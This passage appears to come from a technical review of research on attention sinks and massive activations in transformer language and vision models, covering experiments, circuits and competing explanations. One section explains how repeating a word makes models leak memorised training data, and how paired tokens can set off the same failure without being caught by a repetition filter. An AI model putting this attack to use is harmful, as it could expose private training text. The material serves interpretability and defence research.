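They traced part of the failure to length itself. When tokens are further apart than any in training, Llama-2's attention scores become much larger than usual. Capping the distance prevents this, but attention then spreads over more and more tokens. Han and colleagues proved that if all scores lie between $-B$ and $B$, the entropy $H$ of the attention weights, which measures how spread out they are, grows without limit as the number of tokens $n$ increases:

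$$H \ge \ln n - 2B$$

The same limit affects a sink, because the score it needs rises with the length of the text. A model whose scores can't keep rising would gradually lose its no-op on very long texts, even with the first token still in the cache.

Han and colleagues found that a sliding window also failed, even though it limits both how far back each token attends and how many tokens it attends to. LM-Infinite therefore lets each token attend to the first few tokens as well as a window of recent ones, and treats any distance beyond the training length as equal to that length. This kept Llama-2's loss stable on a text of 200 million tokens. On texts of 16,000 tokens, the average loss was 6.43 with no initial tokens and 1.03 with one (perplexities of about 620 and 2.8). Keeping up to 100 made almost no further difference.

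Han and colleagues argued that the first tokens matter because of what heads copy from them, not because attending to them is a no-op. They projected the vectors in Llama-2's residual stream after the second layer onto a plane, and the first 25 or so tokens fell in areas far from all the others. They argued that a head's output normally depends on the value vectors of these unusual tokens, so without them the output can't reach its usual range.

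The two explanations emphasize different parts of the same change. When a head loses its first token, its output changes by

$$\bar{o} - o = A_0\,(\bar{o} - v_0)$$

Xiao and colleagues' explanation depends on $\bar{o}$, the ordinary tokens' contribution, which the sink had kept small, while Han and colleagues' depends on the loss of $v_0$, the first token's value vector. Setting $v_0$ to zero while leaving the first token's score in the denominator could distinguish the two explanations. The model's output should barely change if the sink is a no-op, but the model should fail if heads need the information they copy from the sink.

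Neither group ran this test. Gu and colleagues later found that the first token's value vectors are unusually short in LLaMA3-8B, which favors the no-op explanation. The map of unusual vectors doesn't contradict this, because a token can have an unusual vector in the residual stream and still have a short value vector.

### Registers in image models

The problem in the third project was that DINOv2, a vision transformer from Meta, did worse than its predecessor, DINO, when used to find objects in images. Both models learn from images without labels. LOST, a method that finds objects using a model's internal maps, correctly located an object in 61.9% of images with DINO but 35.3% with DINOv2 on a standard test, although DINOv2 was better at many other tasks.

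Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found bright spots in DINOv2's attention maps, often over plain background. About 2% of the patches had output vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest. These patches closely resembled their neighbors in the image, so the model could discard their content without losing much information. The long vectors appeared around layer 15 of 40, after a third of training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes.

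To find out what these vectors contain, the researchers trained simple classifiers on single patches. A classifier could identify a patch's position in the image 41.7% of the time from an ordinary patch, but only 22.8% from a long-vector patch. The long vectors also preserved less of the patch's colors. But they contained far more information about the image as a whole. A classifier could name the type of aircraft in a picture 79.1% of the time from one long-vector patch, compared with 17.1% from one ordinary patch.

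Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model reuses uninformative patches to store, process and retrieve information about the whole image. They added blank tokens, called registers, for the model to use instead, and discarded their outputs. When they retrained DINOv2 with four registers, the long vectors disappeared from the image patches and LOST's accuracy rose from 35.3% to 55.4%. A single register was enough to remove the visible spots.

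A store of information differs from a no-op because it is useful only if heads copy from it. Bondarenko and colleagues had described outliers at background patches in another vision transformer three months earlier and explained them as a no-op, but Darcet and colleagues didn't cite that work. Darcet and colleagues' classifiers show that the long vectors contain the information, but not that later layers use it.

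An appendix on OpenCLIP, a model trained on images with captions, gives some support to the no-op explanation. Registers didn't improve LOST's accuracy with this model; it fell from 38.8% to 37.1%. This seems to be because the researchers ran LOST on OpenCLIP's value vectors instead of its keys. In the image they examined, the spots were visible in the keys and queries but not in the values. They inferred that the value matrix maps the outliers to almost nothing, and left the matter for future work. A head that attends to such a patch would copy very little from it, as with SEP in BERT.

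Xiao and colleagues noticed the parallel between registers and their own attention sinks. They wrote that registers, unlike sinks, hold global information, but also suggested that both were the same phenomenon and common to all transformers.

Later work on image models hasn't fully resolved what the outliers do. Registers can carry information in a model designed to use them that way. For example, *VGGT-Ω* (2026) describes a model that uses registers to exchange information between several images and then reuses them for other tasks. But that doesn't establish what outliers do when a model develops them on its own.

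Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found that fewer than ten neurons in one MLP layer of OpenCLIP appear to produce the outliers. Switching off neurons of this kind lowered the model's image-recognition accuracy by about 20%. When the researchers moved the neurons' activity to an extra token that started as a vector of zeros, accuracy stayed the same. The model therefore needs the outliers, but they don't have to be at any particular patch, much as Llama-2 could use line breaks in place of a book's first words.

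In DINOv2, the extra token also came to hold information about the whole image, so a token can take over as a sink while collecting such information. Jiang and colleagues add that an attention bias can replace the token. If that bias is the same for every image, it can't store anything about a particular one, which would suggest that the model mainly needs the sink.

Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, tried to measure directly how much the rest of the model uses the outliers. They removed the five most active features from the outlier patches of a small DINOv2 model, and the similarity between its original and altered outputs fell by only 0.31%. When they did the same to the registers in a version that had them, the similarity fell by 48.17%.

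The small effect at the outliers seems to favor the no-op explanation, but Darcet and colleagues had found no outliers with unusually long vectors in DINOv2 models of this size. Varma and colleagues selected the longest 2.37% of patch vectors, which in a small model may just be ordinary patches. The large effect at the registers is also hard to interpret, because removing the five least active features lowered the similarity by almost as much (47.05%).

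## 2024 and 2025: Controlled studies ask when sinks form and why they help

Most of the researchers who explained attention sinks in 2023 came across them while working on other problems, and their evidence came largely from models that other people had trained. From early 2024, several groups studied sinks directly. They changed individual numbers inside trained models to see what broke, and they trained small models, varying one factor at a time.

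### Massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, examined the extreme values that had troubled quantization engineers. (The Sun and colleagues who traced such values to early MLP layers in 2026 are a different group.) The 2024 paper defines a massive activation as a value in the residual stream that exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In Llama-2-7B, a short sentence produced about 40,000 values in each layer, at most four of which qualified. The largest was about 2,600, and the median was 0.2.

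In Llama-2-7B, these values are always in coordinates 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. They appear abruptly in layer 2, stay almost constant until layer 30 and then fade. In Llama-2-13B and GPT-2, only the first token has them. In Llama-2-70B and Mixtral, commas and words such as "and" or "of" can have them too.

From layer 3 on, the attention heads of Llama-2-7B concentrate on the two tokens with massive activations. Sinks at punctuation, which the causal mask doesn't explain, therefore have massive activations like sinks at the first token.

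Massive activations are distinct from the outliers that Dettmers and colleagues described in 2022. Using a similar definition of outliers, Sun and colleagues found 10 outlier dimensions in Llama-2-7B and 25 in Llama-2-13B, none of which contained massive activations. This makes it less likely that zeroing the outliers in the 2022 experiment had its effect by removing attention sinks.

Sun and colleagues then changed the massive activations at the layer where they first appear. Setting them to zero in Llama-2-13B raised perplexity from 4.88 to 5,729. In Llama-2-7B, perplexity became infinite and average accuracy on five tests fell from 69% to 37%. Zeroing the same number of ordinary values had no effect. Setting the massive activations to their average over 100 texts, instead of zero, left both models' performance almost unchanged.

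Replacing activations with their averages hid the first token's constant contribution from circuit researchers in 2022, but comparing the effects of averaging and zeroing the activations reveals it. These two models depend heavily on the massive activations, but not on any information in them about the particular text. Sun and colleagues concluded that the values act as fixed biases.

If so, a model that has such biases built in shouldn't need to create them. The researchers gave each head an extra learned key $k'$ and value $v'$, which don't belong to any token:

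$$o_i = \frac{\sum_{j \le i} e^{s_{ij}}\, v_j + e^{q_i \cdot k'/\sqrt{d}}\; v'}{\sum_{j \le i} e^{s_{ij}} + e^{q_i \cdot k'/\sqrt{d}}}$$

The researchers trained three versions of GPT-2, which performed equally well. Massive activations appeared in the ordinary version and in one with a dedicated sink token, but not in the one with extra keys and values. This is probably because a sink token passes through the same layers as any other token, so the model still has to build a vector that gives it a suitable key in every head. The extra parameters supply that key directly.

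Sun and colleagues also questioned the idea that registers in image models store information about the whole image. They replaced every register vector, in every layer, with its average over 10,000 images, so the registers could carry no information about any particular image. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, changed by at most 0.2 percentage points in all four model sizes, though registers could still carry information that matters for other tasks. Varma and colleagues later saw a large effect whichever features they removed from registers, perhaps because removing features disturbs the constant part that averaging preserves.

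### Which models need them

The claim that massive activations are indispensable was based on tests of two Llama models and one image model. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on many more language models in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, with a start marker in front of each text. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text for some of these models.

| Model | Unchanged | Massive activations set to zero | Set to their average |
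|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

The finding that the values are constant held up well, but the finding that models collapse without them did not. Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator of which models would collapse, only a weak tendency for the damage to be worst where the values appear suddenly and then stay constant, as in Llama-2-7B.

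The design of the test may explain some of this, because the researchers zeroed the values only where they first appear. In Falcon-2-11B, whose perplexity rose only from 4.91 to 5.28, the values grow in several steps across the middle layers, so later layers may have partly restored what the researchers removed. A small rise in perplexity in such a model doesn't prove that it can work without massive activations.

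Owen and colleagues also tested the extra keys and values in a Llama-style model with a billion parameters. They concluded that this remedy works in some models but not in others.

### Growing sinks from scratch

In October 2024, Gu and colleagues reported a long series of training runs to find out when sinks form. Their standard model was a small Llama with about 60 million parameters, not counting its vocabulary, trained on 5 billion tokens. By their measure, 18% of its heads had a sink at the first token.

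In a 20,000-step training run, sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and then grew stronger. A lower learning rate delayed and weakened them, and they disappeared when the researchers cut the training data far enough. Sinks are therefore learned, rather than an immediate consequence of the architecture. Even a small model with 14 million parameters had them.

| Change to the standard model | Heads with a sink at the first token | Validation loss |
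|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| No information about position | 20.4% | 3.81 |
| Five times as much weight decay | 41.1% | 3.80 |
| Extra learned value in each head | 17.5% | 3.73 |
| Extra learned key in each head, with a value of zero | 0.0% | 3.72 |
| Sigmoid instead of softmax | 0.4% | 3.70 |
| Sigmoid, with weights rescaled to sum to one | 30.2% | 3.74 |

When Gu and colleagues added an extra key with a zero value vector, it replaced the first token as the sink. The key became a sink in 73% of heads, even though heads could copy nothing from it. When they instead gave the key a fixed value vector and made that vector longer, attention gradually returned to the first token. This is direct evidence that an effective sink needs a value vector that adds little to the output.

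The last two rows test the rule that attention weights must sum to one. With sigmoid attention, each weight depends only on its own score:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \mathrm{sigmoid}(s_{ij})\, v_j$$

With unscaled sigmoid attention, a head can output almost nothing by giving every token a low score, and almost no sinks formed. Rescaling the same weights to sum to one brought the sinks back. In a model with a billion parameters, unscaled sigmoid attention reduced the share of heads with a sink from 45% to 2.5% and left no massive activations, though loss was slightly higher, at 3.10 against 3.07. This experiment isolates the cause much more cleanly than earlier work, in which Bondarenko and colleagues inferred it from outliers and Xiao and colleagues from a failed cache.

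The runs also showed that the sink doesn't have to be at the first token. When Gu and colleagues replaced the first two tokens of every training text with random ones, the sink moved to the second. When they put one fixed token in second or third place throughout the training data, the sink moved there. When Kaul and colleagues let the first ten tokens of each text attend to one another freely, the fifth became the sink. A sink has to be visible to most of the text, so it falls on an early token, but the training data help determine which one.

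Gu and colleagues reported that the arrangement of heads didn't affect whether sinks emerge. Sun and colleagues qualified this result in 2026, when they found that enlarging each head from 8 to 128 coordinates steadily increased both the share of heads with sinks and the size of the massive activations.

### The optimizer's part

Kaul and colleagues also ran the kind of test that Miller had asked for in 2023. They trained two GPT-2 models that were identical except that one had 1 added to the softmax denominator. The first token received the most attention in 53% of all pairs of a head and an attending token in the ordinary model, compared with 2% in the modified model. Miller had expected the change to remove the outliers, but they remained.

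To find another cause, Kaul and colleagues changed the optimizer. They measured outliers by kurtosis, which is about 3 for normally distributed values and higher when a few values are extreme. Kurtosis was 140 with Adam and about 3 with plain gradient descent (SGD). Elhage, Lasenby and Olah had blamed Adam in 2023 but had not tried an alternative. Because SGD trained the model more slowly and less well, Kaul and colleagues designed a variant of Adam that rotates the gradients so that no single coordinate is special. Using it with the modified softmax, they trained models that could be quantized to 4 bits with almost no loss in performance.

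Kaul and colleagues concluded that sinks and outliers are unrelated. This seems right for the outliers that occur at every token, but too strong for massive activations. Gu and colleagues also trained with a version of Adam, but their models had no massive activations once each head had an extra key. Kaul and colleagues considered a link plausible for the most extreme values, which occur at the first token.

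### A task small enough to analyze

In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) looked for the simplest setting in which a sink forms. Their Bigram-Backcopy task uses sequences of characters that begin with BOS. After most characters, the next one is random, with probabilities that depend only on the current character. But after any of three trigger characters ("t", "e" and the space), the next character is a copy of the one before the trigger, so "he" is followed by another "h".

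They trained a transformer with one head and one MLP layer on this task. The MLP layer learned the probabilities and the head learned to copy. The head attended to the previous character at a trigger and to BOS everywhere else. BOS had the shortest value vector. Switching the head off ruined the copying but left the other predictions unchanged.

This model is simple enough to show mathematically why training produces a sink. Take a character that isn't a trigger. Let $\alpha$ be the score it gives BOS, $\beta$ the value vector of BOS, $M$ the number of other tokens, all with a score of 0, and $S$ the sum of their value vectors. The head's output is

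$$o = \frac{e^{\alpha}\beta + S}{e^{\alpha} + M}$$

The MLP layer already gives the right probabilities, so any output that favors some characters over others makes the prediction worse. Two pressures follow:

- If $\beta$ is close to zero, the harm comes from $S$, and a higher $\alpha$ reduces it. The excess loss shrinks roughly as $e^{-2\alpha}$, and so does the gradient. Solving $d\alpha/dt \propto e^{-2\alpha}$ gives $\alpha \approx \frac{1}{2}\ln t$, where $t$ is training time.
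- If $\alpha$ is large, the output is almost entirely $\beta$. Training then removes whatever in $\beta$ favors particular characters, which leaves a short vector.

A short value vector thus favors attention to BOS, which in turn shortens the vector further. Guo and colleagues call this mutual reinforcement. Their result supports Bondarenko and colleagues' claim that the gap in scores keeps widening for as long as training continues, but it also shows that the growth slows down. Each tenfold increase in training time adds only about 1.15 to the score.

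The theorem doesn't prove that the head must form a sink. With $\beta = -e^{-\alpha}S$, the output is zero for any $\alpha$, because BOS cancels the other tokens. But the proof assumes that every text contains the same number of each character. Real texts differ, so a fixed $\beta$ can't cancel the other tokens in every text. Ran-Milo later proved that a sink is necessary in a task that *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (2026) describes as an adaptation of this one.

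Guo and colleagues also found that replacing softmax with ReLU eliminated the sink. In their experiments, massive activations (extreme values in the residual stream) appeared only in models that had at least three layers, used softmax, and were trained with Adam. Training with SGD instead removed the massive activations but left the sinks, so a sink can exist without them.

Large models behaved in much the same way. One head in the middle of Llama-2-7B attends to the first token when the text is a Wikipedia article, but to other tokens when it is computer code. Switching the head off made the model much worse at predicting code and hardly affected its predictions of ordinary prose. Earlier work had described the same behavior as a no-op in 2019 and as a resting induction head in 2021, but this experiment also measured how much the model loses without the head in each state.

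Guo and colleagues also examined versions of the open model OLMo-7B saved at different stages of training. In the layer they studied, attention to the sink tokens rose quickly to over 90%, and the value vectors at those tokens shrank. The evidence comes from one short prompt, and the researchers said it was inconclusive whether the score grew logarithmically in this model.

### Sinks and over-mixing

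These studies explain why an individual head would use a sink, but not why large models keep so many heads inactive so much of the time. Barbero and colleagues proposed in 2025 that sinks protect the network as a whole from mixing tokens together too much. (Xiangming Gu, the first author of the training study, is also one of the authors.)

Researchers call the extreme case, in which all the tokens' vectors become nearly the same, rank collapse. A related problem, representational collapse, makes the last two tokens of a long text hard to tell apart. Barbero and colleagues measured mixing by how much a small change to token $i$ at the start of the network can change token $j$ after $L$ layers. Writing $h$ for a token's vector in the residual stream, they proved that

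$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial h_j^{(L)}}{\partial h_i^{(0)}} \right\rVert \;\le\; C^L \sum_{\text{paths from } i \text{ to } j} \bar{A}^{(L)} \cdots \bar{A}^{(1)}$$

A path consists of one token from each layer. Each factor $\bar{A}$ is the attention between two successive tokens on the path, summed over heads, plus a term for information that stays at the same token. The constant $C$ limits how much a layer can amplify a change.

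BOS attends only to itself, so a change to a later token can't travel through it. Attention to BOS therefore leaves less weight for paths between other tokens. If each layer has one head that leaves half its attention for ordinary tokens, a path that moves between tokens three times has a weight of at most 12.5%. If the head leaves only a tenth, the limit is 0.1%. The proof gives an upper bound and treats the attention weights as fixed, so it doesn't establish how much mixing takes place.

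The researchers tested the effect in a real model, Gemma 7B, by changing one word in a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracking how far the change spread through the other tokens' vectors. The change spread much further when they removed BOS from the prompt, and attention became more even.

This confirms that the sink limits mixing in Gemma, but it doesn't show that a model trained without a sink would mix too much. How much a model depends on BOS also varies with its training. In the researchers' small models, removing BOS raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56 if BOS had always come first in training. If BOS had not always come first, the loss without it was 2.70, and the model used whatever token came first as its sink.

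The predictions about context length and model size provide better evidence. Longer texts and deeper networks mix information between tokens more, so they should produce stronger sinks. Barbero and colleagues trained models with about 120 million parameters on texts of different lengths, using the same total amount of training data. Sinks were almost absent at 128 tokens and much more common at greater lengths, although the models' losses were similar. The no-op explanation doesn't obviously predict this, because a head that can attend to only 128 tokens also needs a way to do nothing.

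For model size, they compared three Llama 3.1 models, counting a head only if BOS received more than 80% of its attention on average.

| Model | Layers | Heads | Heads with a strong sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78% |

The paper's introduction describes the last result as almost 80% of the attention, but the figure in the table is a percentage of heads. If 78% of heads give BOS over 80% of their attention, BOS receives at least 63% of the total. The trend fits the prediction, but the three models differ in more than depth. A larger model may simply have more specialized heads, each needed less often.

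### Whether over-mixing competes with the no-op

The over-mixing account largely restates the no-op account at the level of the whole network, because a head that does nothing also mixes no information between tokens. Barbero and colleagues write that sinks help heads build approximate no-ops, and they compare their example, the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B, to the Bigram-Backcopy task.

A head in which each token attends only to itself mixes nothing, but it still adds that token's value vector to the residual stream. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns* considers such heads as another way to prevent over-mixing. If preventing mixing were all that mattered, they would do as well as sinks. But sinks typically have short value vectors, which suggests that adding little to the residual stream matters too.

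The over-mixing account explains why a network would keep more heads inactive as it gets deeper and processes longer texts. It can't explain why the Llama-2-7B head is inactive on prose but not on code, which depends on what the head does. It also doesn't show that a model needs sinks to limit mixing, because sigmoid attention can do so by making all the weights small. Gu and colleagues' models with sigmoid attention had almost no sinks.

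Later measurements are consistent with this. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports a mixing score, which is high when attention is evenly spread. In several models, the score falls from 0.7–0.75 to 0.3–0.4 after the first few layers. This doesn't settle the matter, because the score would also fall if many heads attended only to the previous token.

The evidence that models need sinks is even weaker for models that don't write from left to right. Diffusion language models fill in a whole text over several rounds and have no causal mask. *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites experiments by Rulli and colleagues in which these models' sinks moved or vanished between rounds, and blocking the strongest ones did little harm.

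### Why repeating a word breaks a model

Research on sinks also explained a failure that had seemed unrelated. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word could lead it to produce other text, including passages memorized from its training data. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traced the failure in open models to the mechanism that creates attention sinks.

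In Llama-2-7B, they found two stages. The first attention layer marks the first token, and a few neurons in the next layer's MLP respond to the mark by writing very large values into the residual stream. Setting these neurons to zero made the large values shrink. (Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, later identified a single coordinate of such an MLP's input that controls whether massive activations appear.)

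The model has no direct signal for which token is first, so the first layer detects it as the token with no others to attend to. Heads in this layer tend to attend to tokens other than the current one. The first token can attend only to itself, so its output contains only its own value vector.

A long run of one word looks the same. If every token a head can see has the value vector $v$, the output is $v$ whatever the attention weights are. A prompt normally has other words before the run, but their influence fades. If scores differ by at most $R$, then $k$ earlier tokens followed by $n$ repetitions get no more than this share of the attention:

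$$\frac{k}{k + n e^{-R}}$$

With $k = 10$ and $R = 4$, the limit is 35% after 1,000 repetitions and 5% after 10,000. Yona and colleagues proved that the last repetition's vector converges to the vector of the word on its own. The model then marks the repeated words as first tokens, and they all become attention sinks. This took about 450 repetitions in Llama-1, 1,000 in Llama-2 and 4,000 in Llama-3.

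Gu and colleagues had already seen a sign of this when they fed models a text of one repeated token. The share of heads with a sink at the first token fell to zero in Llama and Mistral models, because every token had massive activations and attention was spread among them. In GPT2-XL, which adds a learned vector for each position, the share was still 62%.

The mechanism also predicted a new attack. In Llama-2, different first-layer heads detect the first token for different groups of words, so two words from the same group, such as "Sch" and "Com", can set off the same response without any repetition. A filter that blocks repeated words would miss this attack.

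To repair the models, Yona and colleagues held one neuron's activation at a harmless level for every token after the first. In one example, the repaired Llama-1 kept repeating its word. In Llama-1 and Llama-2, scores on five benchmarks mostly changed by less than one percentage point, though one fell by 1.8. Mistral's scores fell on all five, by 0.5 to 1.1 points.

The explanation is incomplete. Some words never turned into sinks in Llama-2 however often the researchers repeated them, and the way the first layer detects the first token was specific to that model. Yona and colleagues also don't know why the extra sinks would make a model reveal its training data. Their example of a leak loosely paraphrases a web page about 3D printing and comes from Pythia-12B, a model in which they didn't identify the neurons.

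## 2026: Researchers trace the weights and disagree about the purpose

Yona and colleagues had outlined how Llama-2 marks its first token and turns the mark into very large values. In 2026, several groups filled in the steps before and after. They largely agree on how Llama models produce sinks, but not on what sinks are for or what ultimately causes them.

### From a trigger direction to a fixed key

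In March 2026, Sun and colleagues followed the process in Llama and Qwen models from the MLP layer to the attention pattern. An MLP layer in these models multiplies a token's normalized vector $h$ by two matrices and passes one of the results through a nonlinear function. It then multiplies the two results coordinate by coordinate and maps the product back to the residual stream. In Llama-2-7B, the nonlinear function hardly changes its input for tokens that get massive activations, so the output is quadratic in $h$. In an outlier dimension $k$, a single direction $u$ accounts for nearly all of it:

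$$\mathrm{MLP}(h)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(u \cdot h)^2 = \lambda_k\, D \cos^2\theta$$

Here $u$ has length 1, $\theta$ is the angle between $u$ and $h$, $D$ is the number of coordinates, and $\lambda_k$ is an unusually large constant. With $D = 4096$, a token whose cosine with $u$ is 0.5 gets an output of $1{,}024\,\lambda_k$, and one whose cosine is 0.05 gets about $10\,\lambda_k$, so a tenfold difference in cosine produces a hundredfold difference in output. The outlier dimensions share almost the same trigger direction $u$, so they become extreme together and in fixed proportions.

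Three further steps lead to the sink:

1. The residual stream carries the extreme values through the middle of the network. Later layers typically add only a hundredth to a thousandth as much to these coordinates, until one or more layers near the end write the opposite values and cancel them.
2. Because the extreme coordinates keep their proportions, normalization makes the vectors of all these tokens nearly identical.
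3. Each head's key matrix then gives these tokens nearly the same key in every text. In a head with a sink, other tokens' queries lie closer to this key than to ordinary keys.

The first token lines up with the trigger direction because it can attend only to itself. Early attention layers therefore apply the same linear map to it in every text. Sun and colleagues placed every vocabulary token first in seven models, and at least 98% of the tokens got massive activations in each model. The exceptions were mostly rare characters whose vectors had barely changed during training.

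This may also explain sinks at punctuation. Full stops and line breaks have unusually long vectors after the first normalizations, and in many early heads each attends mostly to itself, much like the first token, which can attend only to itself.

Most of this comes from inspecting trained models. The evidence for the last step is thin, since it relies partly on a two-dimensional picture of one head with a sink and one without. To test for causes, Sun and colleagues trained a Llama-style model with 7 billion parameters from scratch, then trained variants that each differed from it in one respect. The table shows the effect of changing the normalization.

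| Normalization | Perplexity | Heads with a sink | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before each layer (standard) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Before and after each layer | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| After each layer, and on queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Replaced by squashing each coordinate separately | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

Normalizing a layer's output limits how much it can add to the residual stream, so extreme values can't build up, but the sinks remained. A model with only attention layers, without MLP layers, also had sinks in 73.9% of its heads, and its largest activation was 637.

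The experiments confirm that normalization matters for massive activations, but they also show that a model can form sinks without the chain that Sun and colleagues describe. Current models usually form sinks through that chain. When it isn't available, models learn to form sinks in another way, which the researchers didn't trace.

### How a Llama model recognizes its first token

In *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a "P0-Sink Circuit" in the first two transformer layers, in which attention gives the first token a distinctive output and the MLP layers amplify it.

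To separate the effects of position and the BOS marker, the researchers removed BOS from texts of up to 64 tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of heads with a sink at position zero fell only from 94% to 89%. Their layer averages imply that the whole difference was in the first two layers. With BOS, about 37% of heads in the first layer and 99% in the second had a sink. Without BOS, almost none in those layers did. From the third layer on, the share was 95% in both cases. Apparently, the model can use BOS immediately but needs two layers to detect which ordinary token comes first.

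Peng and colleagues offer a simple model of what the first attention layer does. Suppose all value vectors have length 1 and share a common component of size $c$, but otherwise point in random directions. The expected squared length of a head's output $o$ is then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert o \rVert^2 = c^2 + (1 - c^2)\sum_j A_j^2$$

The first token gives itself all its attention, so its squared attention weights sum to 1 and its output has length 1. If a token spreads its attention evenly over 64 tokens, its squared weights sum to 1/64, and with $c = 0.5$ its output has a length of about 0.51. In Llama-3.1-8B, the measured length falls from 0.87 at the first token to 0.59 at position 64.

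Length seems a poor signal for the MLP to detect, though, because the second token's output is 0.82 long, only about 6% shorter than the first token's. An experiment on Llama-2-7B points to direction instead. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, took the token at position 10 and moved its attention output $o$ away from the average output $\mu$:

$$o' = \mu + \gamma\,(o - \mu)$$

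When Li and colleagues multiplied only the deviation $o - \mu$ by an increasing factor $\gamma$, the token turned into a sink. Multiplying the whole output $o$ by $\gamma$ did not have this effect. They conclude that high variance causes the sink. But both operations enlarge the deviation by the same factor, and the second also enlarges the shared average $\mu$. The sink therefore depends on the size of the deviation relative to $\mu$. Changing that ratio changes the output's direction, which is consistent with the trigger direction that Sun and colleagues found.

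Li and colleagues also blocked the token at position 10 from attending to anything before it. The token became a sink, although its word and position hadn't changed. This is the most direct evidence that the causal mask makes the first token special in this model. They then traced the signal to neuron 7890 in the second layer's MLP, which responds strongly to the first token and writes to only a few coordinates. One of these is 2533, where the 2024 study of massive activations had found extreme values in the same model.

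In Mistral-7B, by contrast, the share of heads with a sink at position zero fell from 87% to 2% when Peng and colleagues removed BOS. The model's loss also fell slightly, from 2.44 to 2.39. They suggest that Mistral never learned to recognize position zero because it was trained with a sliding window, in which the first token soon drops out of view, but they didn't train a model to test this. Their measure also counts only sinks at position zero, so sinks may have formed at another token.

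The first two layers also stand out in Xu (2026), *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, which tracks three models of about a billion parameters through training. Xu found no head in these layers that specialized in the first token at any stage. In OLMo 1B, sinks first appeared in layer 4 (counting from zero) after 10 billion tokens of training, and in layer 2 only after 264 billion. Xu attributes the absence in the first two layers to the architecture, but the Llama figures suggest that sinks can form there if the text starts with a dedicated marker.

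### GPT-2's position embeddings

GPT-2 can recognize the first token more directly because it adds a learned vector, called a position embedding, to each token according to its place in the text. It also adds biases to its queries. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) show that the sink in the smallest GPT-2 model arises from both.

A query bias adds the term $b^Q \cdot k_j$ to each attention score. Elhage and colleagues had set this term aside, among others, in 2021. Ran-Milo and colleagues found that in layers 4 to 11 it is much larger for the first token than for any other. The first MLP layer turns the first position embedding into a vector with extreme values in three coordinates (138, 378 and 447), and the query biases and key matrices of later heads are unusually sensitive to those three coordinates.

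They tested this on 300 passages of 40 tokens from film reviews, math problems and code. The table shows how much attention the first token received from tokens in the second half of each passage, averaged over all heads in the eight layers.

| Change to the running model | Attention to the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 56.3% |
| Set the query biases to zero | 25.1% |
| Give the first token the second position's embedding | 1.7% |
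| Swap the first two positions' signals as processed by the MLP | 3.5% |
| Swap the raw position embeddings' directions at the same point | 55.7% |
| Set the first token's word vector to zero | 56.1% |
| Skip all MLP layers | 28.3% |
| Remove the three coordinates from the key matrices | 36.7% |
| Remove three random coordinates from the key matrices | 56.3% |

The two swaps are the most informative. Both take place just after the first MLP, but only the one that exchanges the processed signals moves attention away from the first token. Later layers therefore depend on how the MLP transforms the position embedding, and the word itself hardly matters.

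The query biases explain only part of the sink, since nearly half of it remains without them. Ran-Milo and colleagues acknowledge that other components must contribute. Skipping every MLP layer is also a crude test because it disrupts much more than the sink.

### One outline, several circuits

Ran-Milo and colleagues argue that no single circuit produces sinks in all transformers, because sinks also form in models that lack some of GPT-2's components. Many models with sinks have no query biases. Gu and colleagues had trained a model without positional information, Sun and colleagues had trained one without MLP layers, and both models formed sinks.

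Nor is the two-layer circuit of Peng and colleagues general. In Qwen3-8B, the MLP that creates the massive activations is in the seventh layer.

In outline, the circuits for GPT-2 and Llama are alike. Some early computation identifies the first token, an MLP gives it a vector that is nearly the same in every text, and queries in many heads match the resulting key. The circuits differ mainly in the first step, where GPT-2 uses a position embedding and Llama uses the causal mask. This is why repeating one token throughout a text removed the first token's sink in Llama but left it largely intact in GPT2-XL.

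Because models form sinks in different ways, a method that removes them from one trained model may not work on another. Setting the query biases to zero weakens the sink in GPT-2 but has no effect in a model without query biases. Ran-Milo and colleagues also infer that sinks meet some computational need, which training satisfies with whatever components are available. That is plausible, but models with gated attention meet the need without a sink.

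### What circuit methods required

These results show that circuit analysis can explain attention sinks, despite claims that it could not. Ran-Milo and colleagues split attention scores into terms, much as the 2021 framework does, and then remove or swap individual components. Peng and colleagues cite the framework as their starting point and subtract single heads' outputs from the residual stream. Xu finds sink heads with the same kind of test used to identify induction heads.

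Researchers had changed what they compared. The 2022 study of names in GPT-2 small compared prompts that were identical at position zero. The 2026 studies compared position zero with other positions, or a normal model with one that lacked a constant. Circuit researchers could have done this work in 2022 if they had asked the question, since GPT-2 small had been public since 2019 and the methods for zeroing its biases or exchanging its position embeddings already existed.

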